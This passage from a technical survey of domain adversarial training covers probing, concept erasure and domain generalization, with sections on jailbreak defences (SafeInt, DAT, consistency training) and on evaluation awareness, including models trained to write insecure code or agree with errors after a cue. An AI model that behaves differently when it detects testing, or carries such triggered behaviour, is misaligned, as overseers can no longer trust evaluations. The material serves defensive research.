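Although the machinery is similar, the classifier has a different target from the one in domain adversarial training:

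| Method | What training hides | What training keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adversarial training for refusals | The wrapping | Whether the request is harmful |
| LIRA with pairs, for jailbreaks | The bypass | The refusal of the plain request |
| LIRA with a classifier, for unlearning | Whether the subject is forbidden | Behaviour on permitted subjects |

Hiding the subject of a request makes sense for unlearning, where the goal is a model that responds as if it lacked the knowledge. For refusals, it would remove the information the model needs to decide whether to refuse. If harmful and harmless requests had the same distribution of representations, a model that answered every harmless request would also answer every harmful one, and it would be safe only if those answers were useless.

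On multiple-choice questions about offensive cybersecurity, this version lowered Gemma's accuracy from 58 to 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Easley and Farquhar judged 20 of a sample of 128 questions to be ordinary computing knowledge, so they set the ideal score between 30 and 37 per cent. An older method, which pulls the representations of forbidden questions towards a random vector, lowered accuracy slightly more on Gemma (by 24.0 points against 21.2) and less on Llama (18.7 against 22.2). However, models trained with the older method often included nonsense in their free-form answers. Easley and Farquhar tested the classifier version only on unlearning, so these results are not evidence that a classifier helps against jailbreaks.

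### Moving jailbreaks towards requests the model refuses

In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to remove the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests while keeping the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They first trained simple classifiers on the last token's representation in four chat models. From about the eleventh layer onwards, the classifiers could distinguish jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests with over 95 per cent accuracy. Classifiers trained on one kind of jailbreak also recognised two other kinds.

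Wu and colleagues conclude that models fail to refuse jailbreaks because they represent them differently from plain harmful requests. Training a classifier to tell the two apart isn't enough to establish this, since a classifier can also separate French requests from English ones in a model that refuses harmful requests in both languages. Better evidence comes from moving the representations of jailbreaks toward those of plain harmful requests and seeing whether refusals return.

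SafeInt leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits the last token's representation, h, at the twelfth layer:

h′ = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh)

The matrix U picks out a few directions. The edit replaces the values of h along those directions, Uh, with new values, Wh + b. Because the new values depend on h, the edit can change h a lot for jailbreaks and very little for ordinary requests.

One training loss raises the probability that the classifiers label jailbreaks as harmful. Another moves the jailbreaks' representations towards those of plain harmful requests, and away from those of harmless requests and from their own original positions. A reconstruction loss penalises any change to the representations of plain requests, whether harmful or harmless. This aligns representations within a class, as in generalised label shift. The edit is trained to make the classifiers succeed, whereas domain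 adversarial training changes representations to make the domain classifier fail.

In tests on Vicuna 7B, six kinds of attack succeeded on 30 to 90 per cent of harmful requests without a defence, and on 0 to 8 per cent with SafeInt. Translating the requests into other languages succeeded on 30 per cent without SafeInt and 4 per cent with it, although the jailbreaks used in training all came from a different kind of attack. The test set had only 50 requests, so a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent.

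The results on Llama 2 7B are less informative because the model already resisted most of the attacks. Including a few examples of refusals in the prompt also reduced the success rate of every attack to zero, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of response quality, fell from 5.80 to 2.91. With SafeInt, the score was 5.82.

Wu and colleagues also let two of the attacks adapt to Vicuna with SafeInt in place, and these succeeded on at most 6 per cent of requests. This is a better test than replaying old jailbreaks, but neither attack was designed specifically to avoid the edit. The training data contained no harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, so the edit may have learned to treat the wrapping itself as a sign of harm. The main results don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests wrapped this way.

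### An attacker chooses the input

The bounds behind domain adversarial training limit the average error on a fixed distribution. An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail and then uses them repeatedly, so a low average error may offer little protection.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to wrap a request, and the model fails on one of them. Its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but anyone who finds that wrapping can succeed every time. An attacker who picks wrappings at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding it in 1,000 independent tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

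In terms of the Ben-David bound, the attacker replaces the target distribution with one concentrated on inputs for which the attack works. This distribution's divergence from the training data may be close to the maximum of 2. The attacker chooses the distribution after training ends, so the team has no sample from which to estimate the divergence.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through adversarial training on altered input vectors. Five attacks succeeded on 0, 0, 4, 13 and 88 per cent of harmful requests. The average is 21 per cent, but an attacker who can try all five would succeed on at least 88 per cent.

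One response is to give the worst training examples more weight. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average of the adversarial losses Lᵢ with

τ log(mean of exp(Lᵢ / τ))

plus a term that helps to set τ. When τ is large, this is close to the ordinary average, and when τ is small, it is close to the largest loss. Take nine examples with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 5. The average is 0.59, and the difficult example gets a tenth of the weight. With τ = 1, the formula gives 2.76, and the difficult example gets 94 per cent of the weight.

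With this change, the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Mistral 7B fell from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent for one training method and from 10.0 to 5.6 per cent for another. The tests used 40 harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, one version reduced attack success to zero, but its score on harmless requests fell to 65 per cent.

The method protects against the worst *reweighting* of the training examples. Its theory uses KL divergence to measure distance from the training data, and this is infinite for any distribution that includes an example not in that data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a new kind of wrapping, however much weight the hardest known examples receive.

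### Covering more of the data

Hu and colleagues try to reduce the number of wrappings that training misses. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a language model to generate prompts likely to lead to a given response. For each type of harmful request, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model being trained. They then trained that model to refuse these prompts, even after small changes to the input vectors.

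They also prove a bound. If the loss is at most M, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of at most ε, then

|risk on real prompts − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. The risk includes the worst small change to each prompt but averages over prompts, so an attacker can look for prompts where the loss is far above average. The team also can't check ε, because it depends on total variation distance, which Ben-David and colleagues avoided as impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples.

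The table gives the success rates of the strongest single attack and of all five attacks together. The last column gives compliance on XSTest, the question set from the DIAL experiment. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both altered text and altered vectors. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Strongest attack | Any of five attacks | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 99 | 100 | 66.0 |
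| Llama 3 8B, altered vectors | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, altered vectors | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, MixAT | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, DAT | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT gave by far the lowest overall attack success rates, though both models became much less willing to answer XSTest questions. In a separate experiment on Llama, the success rate of the generated-prompt attack fell from 54 to 22 per cent as the number of generated prompts per type of request rose from 1 to 16. At equal compliance, the model resisted 78 per cent of these attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts, compared with 39 per cent after training on the 16 least effective.

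The test favoured DAT, however, because the attack that defeated the other defences generates prompts by the same technique that DAT uses for training. On the other four attacks, DAT did about as well as training on altered vectors alone. The result is therefore closer to adapting to a known kind of attack than to generalising to an unseen one. The paper opens by citing translation and the past tense as simple rewordings that defeat current defences, but its main results don't test either separately.

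### Training for the same answer

*Consistency training* uses the model's own response to a plain prompt as the target for a wrapped version of that prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two forms of it at Google DeepMind. One, which they call BCT, records the model's response to the plain prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the wrapped one. The other, ACT, matches internal activations:

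ACT loss = mean ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h₀ is the activation in the original model, and the mean covers all layers and the token positions at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge.

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. In Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the activations for a prompt containing the user's opinion with those for the same prompt without it. The model avoided sycophancy 49 per cent of the time without any replacement, 65 per cent when they replaced activations at one layer and 86 per cent when they did so at every layer. The gap between the last two figures supports the earlier warning that information can bypass an adversary attached to a single layer.

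BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally on models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but BCT did better on jailbreaks. This may be because some jailbreaks add text at the end of the prompt, which leaves ACT with few shared positions to train on.

Consistency training also prevents the kind of mismatch in the interval example, such as aligning wrapped harmful requests with plain harmless ones, because it pairs each wrapped request with its own plain version. It needs no harmfulness labels. To discourage the model from refusing everything in an unusual format, a team can add wrapped harmless requests with the model's normal answers as targets.

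Consistency training can only extend to wrapped requests the behaviour the model already has. If the model complies with a plain harmful request, the method teaches it to comply with the wrapped version too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding that the method can worsen existing misalignment. The training pairs also cover only the wrappings the team can produce, so an attacker can still look for others.

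### Hiding whether the model is being tested

Safety testing relies on the assumption that a model will behave in deployment as it does during testing. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish testing from deployment, makes this assumption less reliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of six open-weight models. In every model, the probe at the best layer scored a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

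*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies domain adversarial training to this problem, with testing and deployment as the two domains. Its method, Regime-Blind Fine-Tuning, uses gradient reversal at one chosen layer to make the two harder to tell apart. Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment only to the extent that the representations behind its decisions contain information about which of the two it is in. This limit depends on all of that information, including any that a classifier fails to extract.

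Santos-Grueiro trained two open-weight models to misbehave in response to a cue. The behaviours tested were agreeing with scientific errors for a certain kind of user, writing insecure code after a trigger, and revealing memorised private data. Santos-Grueiro raised the adversary weight gradually to find where the behaviour changed, then retrained from the start at fixed weights to check that the change didn't depend on the gradual increase.

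The method reduced the bad behaviour without measurable loss on the tasks. At a moderate weight, sycophancy dropped sharply, and so did the probe's ability to detect the cue. The model also stopped writing insecure code, but a probe could still detect the trigger, so the model may have kept the information that would let the behaviour return. In some runs, a lower weight suppressed the behaviour but a higher one brought it back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes conditional behaviour harder to learn but can't guarantee its removal.

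Label shift would be a problem here too if harmful requests were more common in testing than in deployment. A team would need training data with the same mix of tasks in both domains, so that the adversary removes signs of testing without removing signs of harm. A model that then behaves the same way in both domains may still behave badly, but the tests would be more likely to reveal it.

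## Checking whether domain information is gone

If the domain classifier does no better than guessing during training, that is weak evidence that the domain information is gone. The classifier may be too small or too little trained to use the information that remains, or it may lag behind the encoder, which changes at every step.

The circling example from the discussion of learning rates shows how misleading a lagging classifier can be. The classifier gets every review's domain right when the feature value m and the weight w have the same sign, and wrong when their signs differ. As m and w circle the origin, each case holds half of the time, so accuracy averages 50 per cent. But at almost every step, a new classifier trained on the current features would identify the domain of every review.

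### Training a new classifier

A better test trains new classifiers, called *probes*, once the encoder has stopped changing:

1. Freeze the model and compute representations of examples that played no part in adversarial training. Use equal numbers from each domain and, where labels exist, the same mix of correct answers in each.
2. Train probes of increasing capacity on some of these representations, starting with logistic regression and moving on to networks with one or more hidden layers.
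3. Measure each probe's accuracy on the remaining representations.
4. Repeat the test on the model as it was before training, and on a model fine-tuned for the task without an adversary.

Matching the mix of answers across domains stops a probe from guessing the domain from the answer. Without matching, a probe may be expected to score well above 50 per cent even on a good representation, as in the harmful-requests example, where the expected score was 70 per cent. Scores also vary by chance, with a standard error of about 1.1 points for 2,000 test examples, so 51 per cent is compatible with guessing and 56 per cent is not.

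The comparisons in step 4 show how much domain information the adversary removed. *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (2026) probed Whisper, a speech recognition model, before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The probes separated medical from general speech almost perfectly throughout, scoring at least 0.984 out of 1. An adversary that lowered such a score to 0.6 would have removed a lot of that information.

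*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a very flexible probe may succeed because of its own power rather than the representation. That is a serious problem for research into what a model has computed, but a smaller one here, because the representation is not invariant if any probe can identify the domain of held-out examples. A team can check the procedure by training the same probe on shuffled domain labels. Accuracy well above chance would point to a mistake, such as testing the probe on its own training data.

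### The proxy A-distance

Papers often put the probe's error into the earlier formula for estimating the H-divergence and call the result a *proxy A-distance*:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2 × probe error)

Ganin and colleagues trained either a linear support vector machine or a deeper network on part of the data and used its error on the rest to calculate the distance. An error of 0.5 gives a distance of 0, 0.25 gives 1, and 0.1 gives 1.6.

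The formula assumes both domains count equally. If 90 per cent of the test inputs are book reviews, a probe that always predicts "book" has an error rate of 0.1, which gives a distance of 1.6 even if the two sets of representations are identical. Averaging the error rates of the two domains avoids this.

The distance also depends on the probe. A linear probe may give 0 where a larger one gives 2, so a reported distance means little without a description of the probe. When probes disagree, researchers should report the largest distance, provided that it replicates on fresh data.

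### What Elazar and Goldberg recovered

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) give the classic demonstration in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They used the same gradient reversal layer, but to try to hide the race, gender or age of a tweet's author instead of a domain.

Their encoder was a small recurrent network trained on one of two tasks. The first was to predict whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative. The second was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned anyone, after user names were removed. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and choice of words. The gender and age labels came from a separate collection of tweets by 436 users.

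Each experiment used at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets. Both task answers and both groups were equally common, so guessing would be right half of the time. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and trained on the same tweets. The figures are percentages, except for the adversary's distance from 50, which is in points:

| Task and hidden attribute | Task accuracy without / with adversary | Adversary's distance from 50 | Probe accuracy without adversary | Probe accuracy with adversary |
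|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 / 64.7 | 1.0 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 / 81.5 | 3.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 / 75.6 | 0.5 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 / 72.5 | 0.4 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed little of the information about gender and age, though it looked most successful there because the adversary's accuracy ended within a point of guessing. The probe's lead over guessing fell only from 10.1 points to 8.5 on gender and from 9.4 to 7.3 on age. The training removed more of the information about race, but a good deal remained.

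These figures may be too low. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, accuracy on race was 59.7 per cent instead of 56.0. Probes also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training tweets, with accuracies of 58 to 64 per cent, so overfitting doesn't explain the leak.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They used hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent:

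| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Best of five larger sizes | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Best of five other values of λ | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five adversaries together | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

Most of these changes helped with gender and age, but only the group of five adversaries improved on the standard result for race. The "best" rows make the results look somewhat better than they are, since they show the lowest of five scores. Strengthening the adversary could also hurt performance on the main task. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task at all.

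Giving the adversary a head start, resetting its weights at intervals and adding hidden layers brought no further improvement. A lagging or undertrained adversary is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In a harder version, 80 per cent of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80 per cent of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. The probe was trained on balanced data, so it couldn't use sentiment to predict race. Its accuracy was 73.5 per cent without an adversary, 60.6 per cent with the standard adversary and 58.6 per cent with five adversaries. With larger adversaries it was 64 to 69 per cent, higher than with the standard one.

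Some of the remaining information seems to have come from rare words. The tweets for which the probes consistently predicted the race label contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appeared too seldom in training for the adversary to change their representations much. The same could happen with domains, because a word like "rust" may be rare overall but strongly indicate the domain when it occurs.

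### Tests on newer models

The same weakness appears in BERT. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested five earlier methods for removing race or gender from fine-tuned BERT representations, including an adversarial one. They ran several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. Even with the best earlier method, this accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points above chance across three datasets.

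The paper's own method, Obliviator, reached roughly chance level. It replaces the adversary with a direct measure of statistical dependence, which it reduces in repeated steps. It also worked on frozen representations from GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B. On DeepSeek, it removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy at predicting a person's profession. The tests on these larger models left out the adversarial method because it needs fine-tuning.

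The closest test of an adversary on a recent large model is Liu and colleagues' experiment with hospital summaries and Llama 3.1 8B. Race could be predicted no better than chance from the last token's vector, but it was still detectable in the average over all prompt tokens. A team should therefore probe every position and layer that later parts of the model can read, as well as the vector the adversary used.

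### Removing the information with a projection

If the model is already trained, a team can edit its representations directly. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for the smallest edit that hides a category, such as the domain, from linear classifiers:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, P picks out the directions in which the domain averages differ, and W⁺ undoes W. With two domains, the edit removes a single direction.

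The guarantee holds because a linear classifier's average output for a domain depends only on that domain's average representation. If the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives every input the same output. This is true for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant one.

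After the edit, logistic regression on BERT representations of short biographies predicted a person's gender no better than guessing, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The edit was also about 100 times faster than a linear adversarial method. No adversary of the kind described so far has a comparable guarantee.

But a feature can have the same average in both domains and still be distributed very differently. Suppose a feature is 0 for every kitchen review, −1 for three quarters of book reviews and 3 for the rest. Its average is 0 in both domains, so LEACE leaves it unchanged and logistic regression gives it zero weight. A nonlinear probe can still classify every review correctly by predicting "book" whenever the feature isn't 0.

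In this example, a simple cut-off that labels every review with a value below −0.5 a book review is right 87.5 per cent of the time. The guarantee covers a classifier's expected loss, not its accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking. In the same example, the kitchen review has the higher value in 75 per cent of kitchen–book pairs, although the averages are equal.

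Later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may be able to use domain information that a linear edit leaves behind. The LEACE paper proposes applying the edit at every layer in turn, but this removes only linear information. It also conjectures that no practical edit can hide a category from every nonlinear classifier while keeping the rest of the representation intact, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

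Several later methods try to get closer to that goal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a projection that matches the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. In its strongest form, the projection is applied after a LEACE edit. On the biographies, one version lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4 to 55.9 per cent, where guessing gives 53.5. Accuracy on profession fell by 14.5 points, from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent, compared with 2 points for LEACE. On tweets, the probe still identified race 57 per cent of the time.

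Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a guarantee against nonlinear probes as well. Their method trains an encoder whose output must be independent of the category but must let a decoder that knows the category rebuild the original representation. If both conditions hold perfectly, the encoder removes only the category, but real training doesn't meet them perfectly. On BERT, accuracy was about 56 per cent on gender and 74 per cent on profession. On Llama 3.2 1B, at the setting they highlight, accuracy on gender was still about 63 per cent.

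A linear edit is a useful comparison for adversarial training because it takes little compute. If applying LEACE to an ordinary fine-tuned model gives the same task accuracy and nonlinear probe results as adversarial training, the adversary has added nothing that the probes can measure.

### Why a plot is not enough

Many papers support a claim of invariance with a two-dimensional plot, as Yin and colleagues did for PRADA and Wu and Choudhury did for DIAL. A common method is t-SNE, which arranges points so that close neighbours in the full representation stay close in the plot. If the points from two domains overlap, the domains seem indistinguishable.

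A probe can still separate the domains by combining many small differences. Suppose a representation has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the domain averages differ by 0.3 on every feature. One feature identifies the domain correctly 56 per cent of the time, but the best linear probe on all 100 is right 93 per cent of the time. The typical distance between two reviews is only about 2 per cent larger when they come from different domains, while distances within a domain vary by about 7 per cent, so a plot based on distances could easily show the two domains heavily mixed.

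*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports a similar result for identifying the kind of data used to fine-tune a model. A classifier trained on the model's output embeddings succeeded, although an earlier study that used clustering had not. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that domain information was present but wasn't the main source of variation.

A t-SNE plot can miss a small amount of remaining group information. Saillenfest and Lemberger describe groups in their plots as "indistinguishable" after erasure. One plot shows word vectors in three gender groups after a projection that kept 150 dimensions. Even when the projection kept only 125, a probe identified the group 36.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

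Plots are also open to generous interpretation. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares plots of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with and without domain adversarial training, and describes some of the adversarial representations as more "domain agnostic". In one comparison, however, adding the adversary at the sixth layer gave a plot similar to the one without it, where a probe would have measured any difference.

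Plotting the hidden features of a trained probe on held-out data is more informative, because these features emphasise whatever separates the domains. When Akbari and colleagues did this, the gender groups that earlier methods were supposed to have merged were still visibly separate.

### What a passed test leaves open

A model can give wrong answers on the target domain even when no probe can tell the encoded domains apart. This happened in Zhao and colleagues' interval example, where a task head that was always right on the source was always wrong on the target.

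A probe trained only on inputs of class 0 would reveal the problem, because within that class the encoded number identifies the domain perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes between hiding a category overall and hiding it within each task class. The within-class test needs labelled target examples, and a team that has those should also measure task accuracy on them directly.

Passing the test is also evidence only about the domains included in it. Even if no probe can distinguish books, DVDs and electronics, kitchen reviews may still be identifiable, because the encoder was never trained to hide kitchen vocabulary. The team can run a new probe on kitchen reviews after training, but if they use the result to choose between models, kitchen reviews no longer count as an unseen domain.

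The probe and task results are therefore most useful together. In this table, "chance" means the accuracy expected from the label frequencies alone, and "target" means labelled examples from the domain where the model must work.

| Best fresh probe | Task result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Good on source and target | The domains are aligned in a useful way. Only a comparison with training without the adversary can show whether the adversary helped. |
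| Near chance | Good on source, poor on target | The encoder has matched the wrong classes, or the correct answers depend on the domain. |
| Near chance | Poor on both | The encoder has discarded information the task needs, often because λ is too high. |
| Well above chance | Good on source and target | The model transfers without being invariant, so invariance can't be the reason for its success. |
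| Well above chance | Good on source, poor on target | The adversary may be too weak or attached in the wrong place, but the remaining domain information may not be the cause of the errors. |

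## How well it works on unseen domains

Domain adversarial training is worthwhile only if it improves the model's performance on unseen domains. Most published gains on such domains are below two points. A careless experiment can produce a gain of that size even when the adversary has no effect, so the design of each test matters as much as its result.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose a team has labelled reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and wants to know whether an adversary would help on a product type it doesn't have. A fair test meets five conditions:

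1. The team holds out whole domains. It trains on three product types, tests on the fourth, and repeats this for each of the four. No reviews of the fourth type, rated or unrated, enter training.
2. The team chooses every setting without the test domain, by holding out each of the three training domains in turn.
3. Ordinary pooled training gets a network of the same size and as many attempts at finding good settings as the adversarial method gets.
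4. The team trains each final model several times from different random seeds and reports the spread.
5. The report gives the score on the worst domain as well as the average.

Comparing the adversary with pooled training takes a lot of computation. With 20 candidate settings, the search needs 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 training runs for each method. Five final runs per test domain add another 20 for each method, bringing the total for both to 520.

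Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test domain can make adversarial training appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points above their true average. Comparing that score with a single run of pooled training will make an adversary with no effect seem to add about 1.9 points.

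Repeated runs with different random seeds help separate small gains from noise. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point, and each method is run five times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a half-point gain could easily be noise. More runs can't make up for testing on too few domains, because a result on four product types may not hold for a fifth.

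The worst-domain score matters because an average can hide a serious failure. If a model gains 3 points on each of three domains and loses 5 on the fourth, its average still rises by 1 point.

### Early results on text

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *What's in a Domain?*, met several of these conditions before pretrained language models were common. They trained a convolutional network to identify which of 97 languages a document was written in. The training documents came from five sources, including Wikipedia, and the test documents from seven other collections, including parliamentary proceedings, texts about medicines, and tweets. They used no text from the test collections in training and chose their settings on held-out data from the training sources. They also doubled the size of the pooled network's representation to match their larger models more closely.

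Adding an adversary to the pooled network raised average accuracy from 92.7 to 92.8 per cent, but accuracy on some collections changed more. It rose from 85.2 to 87.7 per cent on the hardest collection, a set of short messages, and fell from 93.1 to 90.2 per cent on the texts about medicines. Li and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, training the network to make the source easier to recognise, and the average rose to 92.9 per cent. Since both approaches raised the average slightly, the gain probably has little to do with hiding the domain.

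The adversary worked better in a network that kept general and domain-specific features separate. The network had a shared encoder trained against the adversary and a private encoder for each source, trained without it. For a document from an unknown source, the model ran each private encoder and kept the most confident prediction. With the adversary, average accuracy rose from 93.7 to 94.9 per cent, and accuracy on the worst collection rose from 88.2 to 90.1 per cent. The private encoders may have helped because they could keep useful information that the adversary removed from the shared one.

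The same pattern appeared on Amazon reviews, with 16 product types for training and four others for testing. Adding the adversary lowered the pooled network's average from 83.6 to 83.5 per cent and raised the average of the network with private encoders from 83.5 to 84.1. Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs for either task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

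Marzinotto, Damnati and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Semantic Parsing with Adversarial Learning for Domain Generalization*, reported gains on semantic parsing, the task of identifying the events a sentence describes and the people and things involved in them. They trained a recurrent network on French Wikipedia articles about archaeology and the First World War. The unseen domain was articles on ancient history from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children.

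Some words have different meanings in the two encyclopedias. In the Wikipedia articles, *arriver* means "to arrive", but Vikidia also uses *arriver à*, "to be able to". Adversarial training raised the parser's score for this verb on Vikidia from 63.4 to 70.0.

Instead of using labels for the subject of each article, Marzinotto and colleagues sorted the training sentences into five clusters of similar sentences and trained the adversary to predict the cluster. On Vikidia, the F1 score for identifying the participants in an event rose from 50.2 to 51.7, compared with 51.3 when the true subjects were used as domains. Clustering also helped when all the training articles were about the First World War (from 43.6 to 45.2), so a team without domain labels can still try the method.

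Marzinotto and colleagues then trained an English parser on *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested it on fiction. The adversary raised the score on fiction from 71.7 to 72.3, and the score on new *Journal* articles from 82.4 to 83.0. Both gains were 0.6 points, so the gap between the domains stayed at 10.7 points. If the adversary had helped by making the parser less sensitive to the domain, the gap should have narrowed. They suggest that the adversary can act as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. In that case, a simpler regulariser might work as well. They don't report how much the scores varied between runs.

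### Question answering with hidden datasets

The best early test was a competition described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019). Ten teams trained question-answering models on the same six datasets, and the organisers scored the models on twelve others. The models had to find the answer to each question within a passage. The teams had sample questions from six of the test datasets but did not even know the names of the other six.

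In *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, Lee, Kim and Park (2019) used a domain adversary, a classifier trained to predict which of the six training datasets a question came from. The classifier took as input the vector that BERT computes at the first position. They trained BERT with a domain confusion loss instead of a reversed gradient, and the best adversary weight was 0.01.

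On the six datasets with sample questions, average F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 54.6 to 56.2, but the share of exact matches rose only from 43.9 to 44.1 per cent. The adversary helped most on questions about film plots (from 53.3 to 57.9 F1) and slightly lowered F1 on biomedical questions (from 60.8 to 60.0).

Lee and colleagues used these six datasets to choose their final model, so their scores there may be too high. The six hidden datasets don't have this problem, and the team reports a gain of over 2 points on them. Fisch and colleagues report a gain of 1.9 points across all twelve datasets and say the adversary helped on nine.

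The gain almost disappeared with a larger model. With BERT-Large, the adversarial submission scored 62.2 and the organisers' baseline scored 61.8. The team and the organisers used different code for their BERT-Base baselines. If they also did so for BERT-Large, the 0.4-point difference may not come from adversarial training. Lee and colleagues give no results from repeated runs.

Other changes raised scores much more. Three submissions built on XLNet, a newer pretrained model, scored between 69.0 and 70.8. The organisers also fine-tuned their BERT-Large baseline separately on sample questions from each of the six known test datasets (674 to 2,948 questions per dataset). This raised its average score on those datasets by 4.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the adversarial submission. A team that can label about a thousand target examples should expect a larger gain from fine-tuning on them than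 from adversarial training.

### A headline gain of 15 per cent

Shrivastava and Wang (2022) report in *QAGAN* that exact matches improved by 15.2 per cent and F1 by 5.6 per cent on out-of-domain questions. They trained DistilBERT on three datasets of 50,000 questions each. The out-of-domain validation sets had only about 126 questions each, so one question was worth about a quarter of a point in the combined score.

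The percentages are relative improvements. In absolute terms, exact matches rose from 30.9 to 35.6 per cent, or by about 18 questions. Unlike the baseline, the better model had also trained on labelled questions from the target datasets and had a new output layer that used the predicted start of an answer to help predict its end. When the baseline trained on the same target questions, it reached 34.0 per cent.

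Three other runs come closer to isolating the adversary's effect, because they kept the baseline's output layer and used no target questions in training. Their F1 scores were between 46.6 and 47.0, below the baseline's 48.3. The adversarial model scored higher than the baseline only with the new output layer, and the results don't include a run with that layer and no adversary.

Larger tests did not support the headline figures. Shrivastava and Wang also trained on the competition's full data and tested on its six known out-of-domain datasets. Average F1 was 45.8 for the baseline, 44.2 to 44.8 with the adversary and the baseline's output layer, and 46.0 with the adversary and the best new output layer. They also had larger test sets for the small-data experiment, of 419 to 2,693 questions each, but report no baseline score on them.

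### Pretrained models with no gain

The clearest negative result on text comes from *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020). Wright and Augenstein held out each domain in turn but gave the adversary an advantage by letting it train on the test texts without their labels, which makes the experiment a test of domain adaptation. They attached the adversary to either a middle layer or the last layer of DistilBERT.

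One task was to classify Amazon reviews of four product types. The other was to recognise rumours among 5,802 tweets about five news events, such as the 2014 protests in Ferguson. The figures are average accuracy for reviews and F1 for rumours:

| Model | Reviews | Rumours |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, pooled training | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| DistilBERT, adversary at layer 3 | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| DistilBERT, adversary at layer 6 | 89.3 | 61.4 |
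| BERT, pooled training | 91.0 | 63.3 |
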